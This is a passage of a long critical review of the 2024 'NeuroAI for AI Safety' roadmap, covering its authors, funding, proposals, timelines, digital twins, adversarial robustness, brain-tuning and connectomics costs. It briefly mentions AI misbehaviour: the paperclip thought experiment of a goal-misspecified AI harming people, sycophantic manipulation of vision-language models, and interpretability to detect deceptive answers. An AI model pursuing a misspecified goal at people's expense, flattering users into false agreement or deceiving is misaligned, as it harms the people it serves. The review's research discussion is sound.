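# NeuroAI for AI Safety: the 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault, Adam Marblestone and colleagues

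## The report, its authors and the response to it

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to build or understand artificial intelligence, and AI to study the brain. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, including unintended harm. Few people work on both. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is a technical roadmap of about 100 pages that tries to join the two fields. It surveys ways neuroscience might make advanced AI safer and estimates what data and equipment these approaches would need.

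### Who wrote it and who paid

Patrick Mineault, a vision neuroscientist who had worked at Google and Meta, led the project as head of NeuroAI research at the Amaranth Foundation. James Fickel, an early investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, founded Amaranth, a philanthropy that funds research on ageing and the brain. It has given or committed more than $50 million, according to its *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*. Amaranth released the roadmap, and the three lead authors (Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng) all listed the foundation as an affiliation and ended their acknowledgements by thanking Fickel. These details suggest that Amaranth funded the work.

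The first version appeared online on 27 November 2024, with 14 authors and seven proposals. The second version, dated 3 April 2025, added Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, as an author. It also added an eighth proposal, to train AI through stages that resemble evolution.

Two of the co-authors run organisations that build tools for neuroscience. Adam Marblestone heads Convergent Research, a non-profit that starts other non-profits, and Andrew Payne heads one of these, E11 Bio, which works on mapping the brain's wiring. It is unclear what either man wrote. Only two chapters name their contributors, Zador's and the one on cognitive architectures, which lists six people. Neither Marblestone nor Payne is named in them. Payne had already spoken on "Connectomics and AI Safety" at the Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), so he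 may well have contributed to the pages on brain mapping.

The authors wrote for neuroscientists and for people who fund safety research. Mineault made the case to neuroscientists in *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an opinion piece in The Transmitter. He had also presented the idea at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, two weeks before the report's release. In the abstract for that talk, *NeuroAI for AI safety*, he linked it to "d/acc", a programme that favours technologies which help defenders more than attackers.

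### How the authors judge a proposal

Mineault and colleagues sort safety problems under three headings, which they took from a framework that the AI company DeepMind published in 2018.

*Robustness* means behaving safely on unexpected or hostile inputs. An out-of-distribution input is one that differs markedly from the data a model learned from. For example, a self-driving car's training data is unlikely to include a child running into a snowy street just as the traffic light fails. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, to make a model get it wrong. In Mineault's example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a pet dog a chihuahua, but confidently labels it a microwave after Mineault adds faint, targeted noise. Attackers can find such noise even without access to a model's inner workings, and language models have similar weaknesses.

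*Specification* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Designers have to express those goals in a form a machine can use, such as a loss function or a reward function. A loss function is the quantity that training minimizes, such as the rate of wrong labels. A reward function scores outcomes for a system that learns by trial and error. Either can fail to capture what the designers intend. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paper clips as possible does so at the expense of human health and safety.

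*Assurance* means being able to check that a system works as intended. One way to check is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour.

The proposals also differ in how much of the brain they would copy. The authors describe this difference using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it does addition. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers as digits and carries from one column to the next. At the implementation level, it has gears or chips. For a brain, the three levels cover what problem it solves, which representations and procedures it uses, and how its neurons carry them out.

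Mineault and colleagues don't choose a single level. Simulating every neuron is many years away and would waste enormous amounts of computing power. Working only at the upper levels might leave out biological details that robustness depends on, and nobody yet knows which details those are. Their position is reasonable, though it also means they don't have to rank their proposals.

Mineault, Marblestone and colleagues assess each proposal in much the same way. They first describe it in enough detail to evaluate, since many of the ideas existed only as white papers, blog posts or short talks. Then they set out what it would take to make the proposal work, such as the tasks, brain areas, animals and amount of data, and judge whether that is feasible. Finally, they identify gaps in research and tools and recommend next steps. The table below lists all eight proposals. The labels in the last column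 are the authors' own, as they appear in Bruce Boyes's summary in the magazine RealKM, *Using neuroscience to help human knowledge contribute to AI safety*.

| Proposal | What it involves | Safety aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train networks to predict how sensory neurons respond ("sensory digital twins"), learn what makes them robust, build that into AI | Robustness |
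| Build embodied digital twins | Model an animal's brain activity and behaviour in a simulated body and world | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring map (its "connectome") and the properties of its neurons | Simulation |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Build formal models, in separate parts, of how people represent, reason and decide | Simulation, assurance |
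| Use brain data to fine-tune AI | Add brain recordings to a network's training | Specification, robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum (second version only) | Train AI in stages that follow the order of evolution | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out from recordings and behaviour what the brain is trying to achieve | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Turn neuroscientists' tools on artificial networks, and bring AI researchers' tools back to the brain | Assurance |

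Three of the rows are labeled "simulation", which is not one of DeepMind's headings. The label describes a method without specifying which safety problem it would solve. Presumably the hope is that a faithful enough copy of a brain would have the brain's good properties, whichever heading they fall under.

### The case for learning from the brain

NeuroAI for AI Safety argues that neuroscience may hold knowledge that safety researchers need and have mostly not used. Its argument starts from humans, the only known agents with general intelligence. They cope with conditions far from anything they have met before, explore the world safely, understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. These abilities depend on the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, both of which neuroscience studies.

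The argument in "NeuroAI for AI Safety" depends mostly on the claim about architecture and algorithms. The claim is convincing for perception. People can tell a dog from a microwave without laws or a good upbringing, so whatever protects them from that mistake is very probably in the visual system. The claim is harder to defend for cooperation. People behave well partly because of how others raised them, partly because of courts and reputations, and partly because no single person can overpower everyone else. An AI system with a brain-like design might have none of these restraints. Mineault, Marblestone and colleagues come close to this point when they observe that identical twins can lead very different lives.

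### "Humans are not safe"

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, reason with systematic biases and favour those close to them, and that a straight copy of the human brain would reproduce these faults along with the strengths. They do not think it would help to choose an admirable person, such as Gandhi, as the template. They also remark that exceptional intelligence does not guarantee ethical behaviour.

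Their reply is to copy selectively, taking the robustness of perception, the capacity for cooperation and the ability to model other minds, and leaving the rest. This reply is stronger for a model of the visual system, which contains no ambition or resentment, than for a simulation of a whole human brain, which contains everything. Removing the dangerous parts of such a simulation would require knowing where they are and whether the useful parts work without them. Mineault concedes in The Transmitter that scientists have characterised many of the most relevant aspects of cognition poorly, including how the brain balances competing rewards and how people simulate one another's minds. Selective copying of the social abilities, which matter most to specification, therefore relies on knowledge that the research programme has yet to produce.

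### "Neuroscience is too slow"

The authors call this criticism common and justified, and give figures to support it. To measure the growth of neural recording, they collected some 44,000 neuroscience abstracts from the preprint server bioRxiv, used a language model to narrow these to 513 promising papers, and added the results to earlier tallies. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrophysiology, which uses electrodes, and every 1.6 years with imaging, which uses microscopes. The computing power behind AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. More recently, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, which is within that range.

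A quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in time t. Over seven years, the period the authors set for their largest projects, electrode recording would grow about 2.5-fold and imaging about 21-fold. AI compute would grow at least 340-fold at the slower rate and about 16,000-fold at the faster one. The authors think that enough money and coordination could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, for a gain of roughly 11-fold over the same period. That would be a great improvement for neuroscience, but it would hardly narrow the gap between electrode recording and AI compute.

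The two curves do not strictly have to meet, because the amount of data a safety method needs may stay the same while AI models grow. It matters more whether the data arrive in time. If the big projects take seven years from the first version, they will finish in late 2031. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that forecast, the projects would finish about four years late. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which would leave eight or nine years to use the results. But Erdil also put the chance of an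 intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

These forecasts also change quickly. At the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters had just moved the expected date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Mineault and colleagues give two answers to the objection that neuroscience is too slow. First, they say the field has changed. The BRAIN Initiative, a large US research programme that began in 2013, has paid for much better recording and mapping tools, and cheap computing lets researchers use a digital model to run many experiments that they could never run on an animal. Second, they argue that the work would be worth doing even if AI safety gained little, because it would speed up treatments for neurological disease. That is a good reason for a health funder to pay,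 but it doesn't help a safety funder who has to choose between this and something else.

If the short forecasts are right, the proposals that can use existing data and tools should come first, such as interpretability and fine-tuning language models on previously collected brain scans. Mineault, Marblestone and colleagues instead call for pursuing all the directions in parallel.

### "It will make AI more capable"

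The authors acknowledge that NeuroAI has mostly aimed to make machines more capable. They say several of their proposals could improve safety "without dramatically increasing capabilities", and they see this as the field's promising niche. They also say some ways of studying and copying the brain could increase the risks.

Mineault, Marblestone and colleagues hope, but have not shown, that their proposals favour safety. In the discussion where they make this claim, they don't estimate how much capability any proposal would add, and their recommendations include no experiment to find out. Parts of the roadmap count against this claim. The contributors to the chapter on cognitive architectures want AI systems that are "qualitatively safer and more capable than those available today", and Zador promises in his chapter AI that learns from less data and acts with more autonomy. An easy test for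 some of the proposals would be to train two copies of a model, one with brain data and one without, and compare their scores on ordinary capability benchmarks as well as on robustness.

This worry is in tension with the previous one. If neuroscience is too slow to make AI safer in time, it is probably also too slow to speed AI up by much, and the leading companies are advancing quickly without it. The capability objection therefore applies most to any proposals that turn out to work soon.

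### What the authors want funded

The recommendations fall into two groups. Academic laboratories could take on the work that mainly needs insight: using brain data to make networks more robust, better tools for mechanistic interpretability, and benchmarks that test whether a model represents the world as people do. Five larger projects need coordinated teams of engineers, and the authors think these could succeed within seven years:

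- recording devices with far higher capacity, both long-lasting electrodes and functional ultrasound, which follows brain activity through blood flow;
- large-scale recordings of animals and people during natural, varied behaviour;
- detailed virtual animals, with bodies and surroundings, whose behaviour researchers can compare with that of real ones;
- a reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons;
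- large AI models that simulate neural activity across many species.

For such projects they suggest a national laboratory, a research non-profit, an ambitious startup or a focused research organization (FRO). In a later proposal, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne describe the FRO, the least familiar of these, as a non-profit startup with a limited lifespan. It hires a full-time team, builds one tool or dataset, hands it to the people who will use it, and moves off its initial funding. They argue that the usual institutions cannot do this work. A university laboratory can't keep dozens of engineers on one goal for five years because of its grant cycles and tenure deadlines, and a company would capture little of the value of a brain map that anyone may use.

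That may well be right, but the roadmap's authors have an interest in how the work is organised. Convergent Research pioneered the FRO model, and E11 Bio is one of its FROs. The Amaranth Foundation funds E11 Bio, credits Peng with leading that investment, and lists Marblestone among its advisers.

### Reception

The authors posted a summary on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place, but it is hard to find a named researcher who has argued at length for or against the roadmap. They thank several well-known people for critical feedback on early drafts, including the neurotechnologist Ed Boyden and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. This feedback doesn't imply endorsement, and neither seems to have commented on the finished document. Boyes's March 2026 article in RealKM, a magazine about knowledge management, summarises the eight proposals accurately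 and offers no criticism. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, a newsletter on brain technology, praises Mineault and Amaranth, but for a later survey of projects that funders might support.

Several funders have begun to support similar work. NIH (2025), the main US funder of medical research, made NeuroAI one of the "innovation domains" of its BRAIN Initiative. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* supports work that links connectomics, simulation and AI safety, and invites researchers to apply neuroscience tools to interpretability. Both clearly overlap with the roadmap, but there is no sign that it caused either decision. Interest was already growing, and Foresight had held its workshop before the roadmap came out.

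The authors have since pursued different projects. Marblestone and Payne asked the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social habits, and listed the roadmap as further reading. Zador is a corresponding author of *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025. This second roadmap deals mainly with machines that handle the physical world badly, learn in brittle ways and waste energy and data. Apart from the brittleness, these are problems of capability and efficiency, which lends some support to the worry that NeuroAI drifts back towards its old aims.

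In *Building AI Neuroscience*, written with Amaranth, Mineault (2026) begins with the complaint that a single neuroscience project can take a decade, and asks whether AI agents that read the literature, form hypotheses and write analysis code could shorten that time. If they can, the AI tools that make the timetable so tight would also help neuroscience keep up. But these agents speed up reading and analysis, and most of the roadmap's large projects also depend on electrodes, microscopes and live animals.

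## Using brain recordings to make AI more robust and easier to inspect

The proposals that could start soonest use brain recordings as training data for AI, or apply neuroscientists' methods of analysis to artificial networks.

### How a sensory digital twin works

A sensory digital twin is a neural network trained to predict how an animal's sensory neurons respond to any stimulus. Most current twins model vision in mice or macaque monkeys, usually in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Mineault and colleagues describe a typical design:

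1. An animal looks at thousands of natural images while scientists record from thousands of its V1 neurons.
2. The network receives the same images, sometimes along with the animal's eye position and pupil size.
3. A shared part of the network, the *core*, turns each image into a set of features.
4. A separate *readout* for each neuron weights those features and adds them up to predict how strongly the neuron fires.
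5. Training adjusts the core and the readouts together to shrink the gap between predicted and recorded responses.

The core is the part that matters for AI safety. It learns from every neuron at once, so with enough data it might capture how an average visual system processes images. Researchers could then analyze it with interpretability tools, find out what makes vision robust, and build that into AI.

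### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues pooled results from ten studies to see how a twin's accuracy grows with recording time. They measured accuracy as V, the share of a neuron's variation that the model predicts, leaving out random noise that no model could predict. Their fitted law is

V = σ(a log t + c)

where t is the recording time, a and c are constants for each brain area, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. To reach 80%, they project that a twin of V1 would need about 3 hours of recording in macaques and 8 in mice. Macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway, would take 26 hours. A single session with Neuropixels, a widely used type of electrode, lasts at most three or four hours. V4 would therefore need implanted electrodes or recordings over several days.

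These figures assume that the core can supply the features each neuron needs. Suppose a neuron responds to an edge and partly ignores where the edge is. If the core passes on only the brightness of each pixel, no weighted sum of its features will reproduce that neuron's behaviour, however long the recording. The authors capture this with a second law:

V = R² × σ(a log t + b log R² + c)

Here R² is the largest share of the variance that the core can capture. If R² is 0.6, the twin reaches only 48% when the σ term is 0.8, and it never passes 60%. A poor core also slows learning, because the part of the response it can't explain acts as extra noise.

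A good core takes far more data to fit than a good readout. Using data from mouse V1, NeuroAI for AI Safety estimates a slope a of 1.13 for the readout and only 0.15 for the core. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the ratio of explained to unexplained variance takes about 1.9 times as much data for a readout and about 100 times as much for a core. Laboratories can build a core by pooling data from many neurons, sessions and animals. The authors tentatively conclude that, with such a core, two or three hours of recording should be enough to model an individual neuron well.

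NeuroAI for AI Safety lists several caveats. Nearly all the studies used still images, processed their data in different ways, and tested the models on images similar to those in training, which is the best case. A digital twin that combines data from several animals is a snapshot that leaves out learning. Macaque vision differs from human vision, and human brain scans average over tens of thousands of neurons at each point.

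Later work supports the idea of a shared core. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching videos. They froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. The resulting models needed less than 30 minutes of data to pass a noise-corrected correlation of 0.65, while models built from scratch for each mouse needed more than an hour. The models with the shared core also did better on stimuli absent from training, such as moving dots and drifting stripes.

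A correlation of 0.65 is well short of the roadmap's target. Squaring it, as Mineault and colleagues did to put studies on a common scale, gives about 42% of the variance. This suggests that 80% is a long way off for anything like natural vision, though it doesn't refute the 8-hour projection for mice, because video is harder to model than still images. Monkeys show a similar gap between areas. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) kept only modelled neurons whose predicted and average recorded responses correlated above 0.4. Although that threshold is lenient, only 52% of the neurons in V4 passed, compared with 84% in V1.

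More data will probably help more than bigger models. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. Accuracy kept rising as they added data but levelled off as they enlarged the model. Language models, by contrast, have improved mostly by getting bigger. Andreas Tolias, a co-author of the roadmap, was a senior author of both this study and the one by Wang and colleagues.

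A twin can also predict well without working like a brain. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined the Wang model as a physiologist would examine a mouse, showing it moving patterns and charting each unit's response. In its early layers they found a group of units that stayed active whatever the pattern, which has no counterpart in the retina. A middle stage looked most like V1. The final stage achieved its accuracy with many specialised feature maps rather than a biologically plausible mechanism, and they call the model only a "partial digital twin". *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) argues more generally that accurate prediction does not determine a twin's internal computations. This is a serious problem for the plan to reverse-engineer vision from a twin, because researchers might work out a mechanism that no animal uses.

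### Whether robustness carries over

The best defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacks on a network as it learns and train it to give the right label despite them. This takes a lot of computing. The most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, took about as much as GPT-3.5 and still do worse than people.

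Some features of an image still predict its label after a small change to the image, while others are just as predictive in the training data but fail once the image changes. Ordinary training uses both kinds, and the fragile ones are far more numerous. Evolution has presumably favoured robust features, so copying the brain's features might be a shortcut to a more robust network.

Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to train a network purely to imitate neurons at scale and then attack it. Earlier researchers had instead added brain data when training ordinary image classifiers, a method the authors call neural data augmentation. The table gives the largest gain from each of the four studies they list.

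| Recordings | Use in training | Test | Gain in accuracy over an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | Match the similarities between the brain's responses to different images | Random noise | 22.5% |
| 188 macaque neurons from a late, object-related area | Match the similarities between responses | Adversarial attack, very small changes | 20.9% |
| 102 macaque V1 neurons | Put a fixed imitation of V1 at the front of the network | Adversarial attack, larger changes | 37.1% |
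| 458 macaque V1 neurons | Predict V1 responses as a second task | Distorted images | 9.0% |

These four gains are all measured against undefended networks, which are easy to beat. Only two of them were measured under adversarial attack. In the 188-neuron study, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of the 4/255 limit in a standard robustness benchmark.

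The biggest gain is the most doubtful. For *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to test seven models with the imitation V1 using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack failed to run on all seven because their front end altered or hid the gradients, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Hiding gradients can defeat a simple attack without making a network more robust, so Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier results overstated the models' robustness.

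They then tested 118 other vision models. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and similarity to human behaviour about 7%. A few specific measures predicted robustness much better, particularly those concerned with texture and shape. This evidence is correlational and comes from mostly ordinary models, so it doesn't rule out a better way of using brain data, but it suggests that making a network more brain-like in general will not make it much more robust.

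### The teacher-student test

Mineault and colleagues compared neural data augmentation with a real defence by replacing the brain with an artificial network they could record perfectly. They used MNIST-1D, a toy task in which each handwritten digit becomes a list of 40 numbers. They first trained a small "teacher" network adversarially until it was robust, then trained "student" networks of the same design, some on the teacher's labels alone and others on both the labels and its internal activity.

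They matched the activity using representational similarity analysis. For a batch of inputs, this records how alike the network's responses are to each pair, which gives a table of similarities. Training then pushes the student's table towards the teacher's. The two networks don't need corresponding neurons, so the method also works between a brain and a machine. The training objective combined the two goals:

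L = (1 − β) L_class + β L_RSA

L_class measures the error on the teacher's labels, and L_RSA measures the mismatch in similarities. The authors say β ranged from 0 to 300. With the formula as written, any β above 1 would reward wrong labels, so either the formula or the range is probably misprinted.

With the smallest training set, students trained on labels alone got 45% of attacked inputs right. Matching the teacher's representations raised this to 62%, although the students saw no attacked inputs in training. Adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most about one percentage point, but the authors estimate that a 1% gain could otherwise take about twice the computing.

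Representation matching therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap, but the teacher had the same design as the student, and the experimenters could read its activity without error. Neuroscientists will never have those conditions. In a repeat of the test on CIFAR-10, the benefit shrank with added noise equal to 5% of the activity's size and disappeared at 10%. The roadmap suggests that a digital twin could supply cleaned-up responses in place of raw recordings. That might remove random noise, but a twin that explains half the variance still has large errors, and more recording from the same neurons won't remove errors caused by a poor core.

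Mineault and colleagues see "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to robust networks, and put more hope in understanding the brain's principles well enough to inspire new algorithms. They want researchers to record how neurons respond to adversarial images, and to compare networks trained on brain data with the best defences. Studies that have since made this comparison are hard to find. It is also unclear how robust the brain's own representations are. A 2022 paper by Guo and colleagues, which the roadmap cites, argued that adversarially trained representations may already be as robust as the corresponding biological ones.

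Adversarial training still leaves a problem for human data to fix, because robust classifiers can categorize images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four leading robust classifiers, which withstood AutoAttack on 42% to 62% of images. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, say as a lion and a race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures it was used to create, each classifier predicted people's choices at about chance level (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants predicted them about 86% of the time.

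This is a harsh test, because the researchers chose pictures on which any person's answer had to differ from that of at least one of the classifiers. But 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A network can resist tiny changes to an image and still place the boundaries between categories differently from people. Brain and behavioural data may be more useful for correcting those boundaries than for defending against attacks.

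### Training on human judgements and brain scans

The simplest way to make a model's categories more human is to ask people how they group things. In a common task, participants see three pictures and pick the odd one out. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher model on such choices, used it to generate a much larger set of human-like judgements, and fine-tuned other vision models on that set.

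The models improved most on broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants. On these, one classifier's agreement with people rose from 36% to 66%, slightly above the agreement between people. The models also improved on ordinary tasks. When they had to learn a category from a single example, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify and people don't, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These are natural photographs, so the result is little evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks. The method used no brain recordings, but its results are some of the best evidence for representational alignment, which means making a model's internal similarities between things match those of a person or a brain.

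Mineault and colleagues argue that a person's answer shows only the outcome of thinking, while brain activity also reflects the process. A model can copy the answers by a shortcut that fails in new situations, and training it on brain activity might prevent this.

The most developed work is on speech. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories. The scans used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. The models became better at tasks that depend on meaning, without losing their basic speech abilities. The roadmap presents the method as validated across three families of model, which is a little generous, since the match with the brain's semantic regions improved in only two of them.

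In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) then trained speech models on several people's scans together. This cut the data needed to predict a new person's brain activity by a factor of five, and again helped with tasks that involve meaning.

Better comprehension is mainly a gain in capability. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet clearly shown brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety. The one attempt they cite, which fine-tuned large language models on fMRI scans of people making moral decisions, found no effect. They suggest that the dataset may have been too small, which is plausible, and recommend at least tens of hours of recording per person. One of the two reading datasets in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), a study of brain misalignment in language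 models, has about 40 minutes per participant (1,211 scans, one every two seconds).

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) is more encouraging, since it at least concerns a recognised safety problem. It links how closely vision-language models resemble the early visual cortex to how well they resist sycophantic manipulation, in which a user talks a model into agreeing with something false. But models can differ in many other ways, so the link doesn't show that the resemblance causes the resistance.

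### When brain data would be worth the cost

The authors say that before anyone pays for large recordings, someone should identify a use for which brain data are better than behavioural data. They suggest that brain recordings might reveal information that behaviour doesn't, such as intent, distrust or deceit, or might provide more bits of information per dollar.

For the economic case they set a benchmark of 10 bits per second, an estimate of the ceiling for many kinds of overt behaviour. Speech is faster, at about 39. They then collected the best reported rates for reading information out of human brains:

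- Electrodes inside the cortex reached 6.6 to 13.3 bits per second when decoding handwriting, speech or cursor movements.
- fMRI reached 7.0 when decoding text.
- Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, reached 16.9, but only with flickering targets whose rhythm shows up in the signal. That reveals where someone is looking and little else, so the authors discount it.
- Functional ultrasound managed only 0.09, though from a very small volume of brain.

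A thin sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain reached 45 bits per second, but researchers had not yet tried it in people. Mineault, Marblestone and colleagues conclude that implanted electrodes, surface electrodes and ultrasound are the best candidates for large-scale use. They rule out fMRI at that scale because each hour of scanning needs a special room, technicians and coolant.

The benchmark's speed requirement is stricter than necessary, and it covers price too briefly. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, each click chose one of six buttons, so it carried at most 2.6 bits. Participants made 203 clicks in about 20 minutes, or roughly 0.4 bits per second, which several brain-reading methods already exceed. But participants earned $12 an hour, so 10,080 usable judgements cost only about $240 in pay. By contrast, an implant requires surgery, and few people will get one for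 reasons other than research.

The rates also measure how well a decoder recovers a message someone is trying to send or a picture they are looking at, not how much a recording reveals about motives or moral reasoning. For safety, the stronger argument for brain data is therefore the first one, that it could provide information people can't or won't give. The main test of that argument so far, on moral decisions, produced a null result.

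### Neuroscience methods for interpretability

Interpretability could improve safety by letting auditors look inside a model for what behavioural tests miss, such as whether a false answer comes from ignorance or deception. Engineers could then correct the fault at its source. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand the brain, a network they didn't design, and neuroscience and interpretability now share many methods.

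| Aim | In brains | In artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Find what a unit responds to | Vary a stimulus and plot the response (a tuning curve) | Do the same with artificial inputs |
| Test what causes a behaviour | Stimulate neurons with electricity or light | Delete units, or swap activity between inputs |
| Trace circuits | Map the wiring | Follow the weights from layer to layer |
| Separate mixed signals | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders |
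| Compare two systems | Representational similarity analysis | Centered kernel alignment, a related measure |

Early work on image classifiers followed the neuroscientists' procedure closely. Researchers found units that seemed to detect curves, plotted how they responded to curves at different angles, and built a circuit by hand that reproduced the main findings. Language models are harder to study this way because most of their units respond to several unrelated concepts. Estimates of the share of units with a single clear meaning range from 0% to 35%.

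Neuroscientists had faced a similar problem and shifted their attention from single neurons to patterns across populations. Interpretability researchers have done much the same with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic strengthened one such feature to make a version of Claude that steered every conversation back to the Golden Gate Bridge. The same technique could in principle suppress sycophancy or dangerous advice.

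Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights, so it is uncertain how much more the field can contribute. Many of neuroscientists' tools were built to cope with noisy, partial recordings, whereas AI researchers can read every weight and activation exactly and rerun an experiment as often as they like. Some of the most powerful remaining tools analyse recurrent systems, whose activity feeds back on itself over time, and have no clear equivalent for the transformers behind most language models. Mineault and colleagues suggest trying these tools on newer recurrent designs, and building networks that are modular or sparse enough to be easier to read.

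Mineault and colleagues see more left to explore in applying AI researchers' tools to the brain than in applying neuroscience's tools to AI. Digital twins are a natural place to start, since they allow measurements and interventions that aren't possible in a living animal. Neuroscience's older tools are still useful for studying the twins too. Bertram and colleagues charted how a model's units responded over time and found mismatches with the mouse that weren't visible in the model's accuracy scores.

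## Simulating brains, bodies and human reasoning

A sensory digital twin copies one part of the brain. Three other proposals in the roadmap would copy much more: the brain's neurons and their connections, an animal's behaviour and body, or the way people reason.

### Why a copied brain might be safer

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons to prefer whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, to other routes to human-level AI. Mineault and colleagues repeat his reasons and raise a doubt about each. First, people have long practice at predicting one another, so people and emulations could predict each other, but perhaps not if the emulation runs much faster than a human mind. Second, an emulation would inherit human values, but these might include aggression and the pursuit of power. Third, emulation would arrive slowly and visibly because scanning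 a brain takes an enormous investment in equipment, but an early, coarse simulation could speed up progress by helping to build the next one. They respond to these doubts by arguing that an emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives.

That is a fair standard, but Bostrom's last reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the roadmap, which aims to make brain scanning about a thousand times cheaper. The cheaper scanning gets, the less warning people will have before emulation arrives. A slow arrival also helps only if emulation is the first form of human-level AI.

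### Mapping a brain with electron microscopes

A biophysically detailed model starts from a connectome. To make one, technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices usually less than 100 nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. They need that resolution because the important features of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, are only 20 to 30 nanometres across. Software then aligns the images into a 3D volume and traces the outline of each cell. People proofread the tracing because the software often splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one.

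The fastest electron-microscope system that Mineault and colleagues cite could image a cubic millimetre in five weeks, using four microscopes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres:

1.3 million × 5 weeks = 6.5 million weeks, or 125,000 years

To finish in ten years would take 12,500 sets of four, or 50,000 microscopes.

Proofreading costs far more than imaging. Volunteers and scientists spent 33 person-years proofreading an adult fruit fly's brain, which is smaller than a poppy seed. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) adapts cost estimates for a mouse brain from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. A human brain is roughly 2,800 times as large as a mouse's. Multiplying the proofreading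 cost by that ratio gives the NeuroAI roadmap's estimate for a human connectome, $20 trillion to $59 trillion. The upper figure is about two years of US economic output.

This extrapolation assumes that proofreading never gets cheaper, but it already has. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of reconstructing one neuron at $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Niccolò Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov, two of the report's five authors, also co-wrote the roadmap, so the report isn't an independent check. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

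### Barcoding neurons

E11 Bio hopes to avoid most of the proofreading by labelling each neuron before anyone traces it. Its method, PRISM, has four steps:

1. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Every infected neuron ends up with a random subset of the tags, which serves as its barcode. There are 2^18 − 1 = 262,143 possible barcodes.
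2. They embed slices of the brain in a gel that swells to five times its original width, which brings fine structures within reach of a light microscope.
3. They stain the tissue for a few tags, photograph it, wash out the stain and repeat, for seven rounds.
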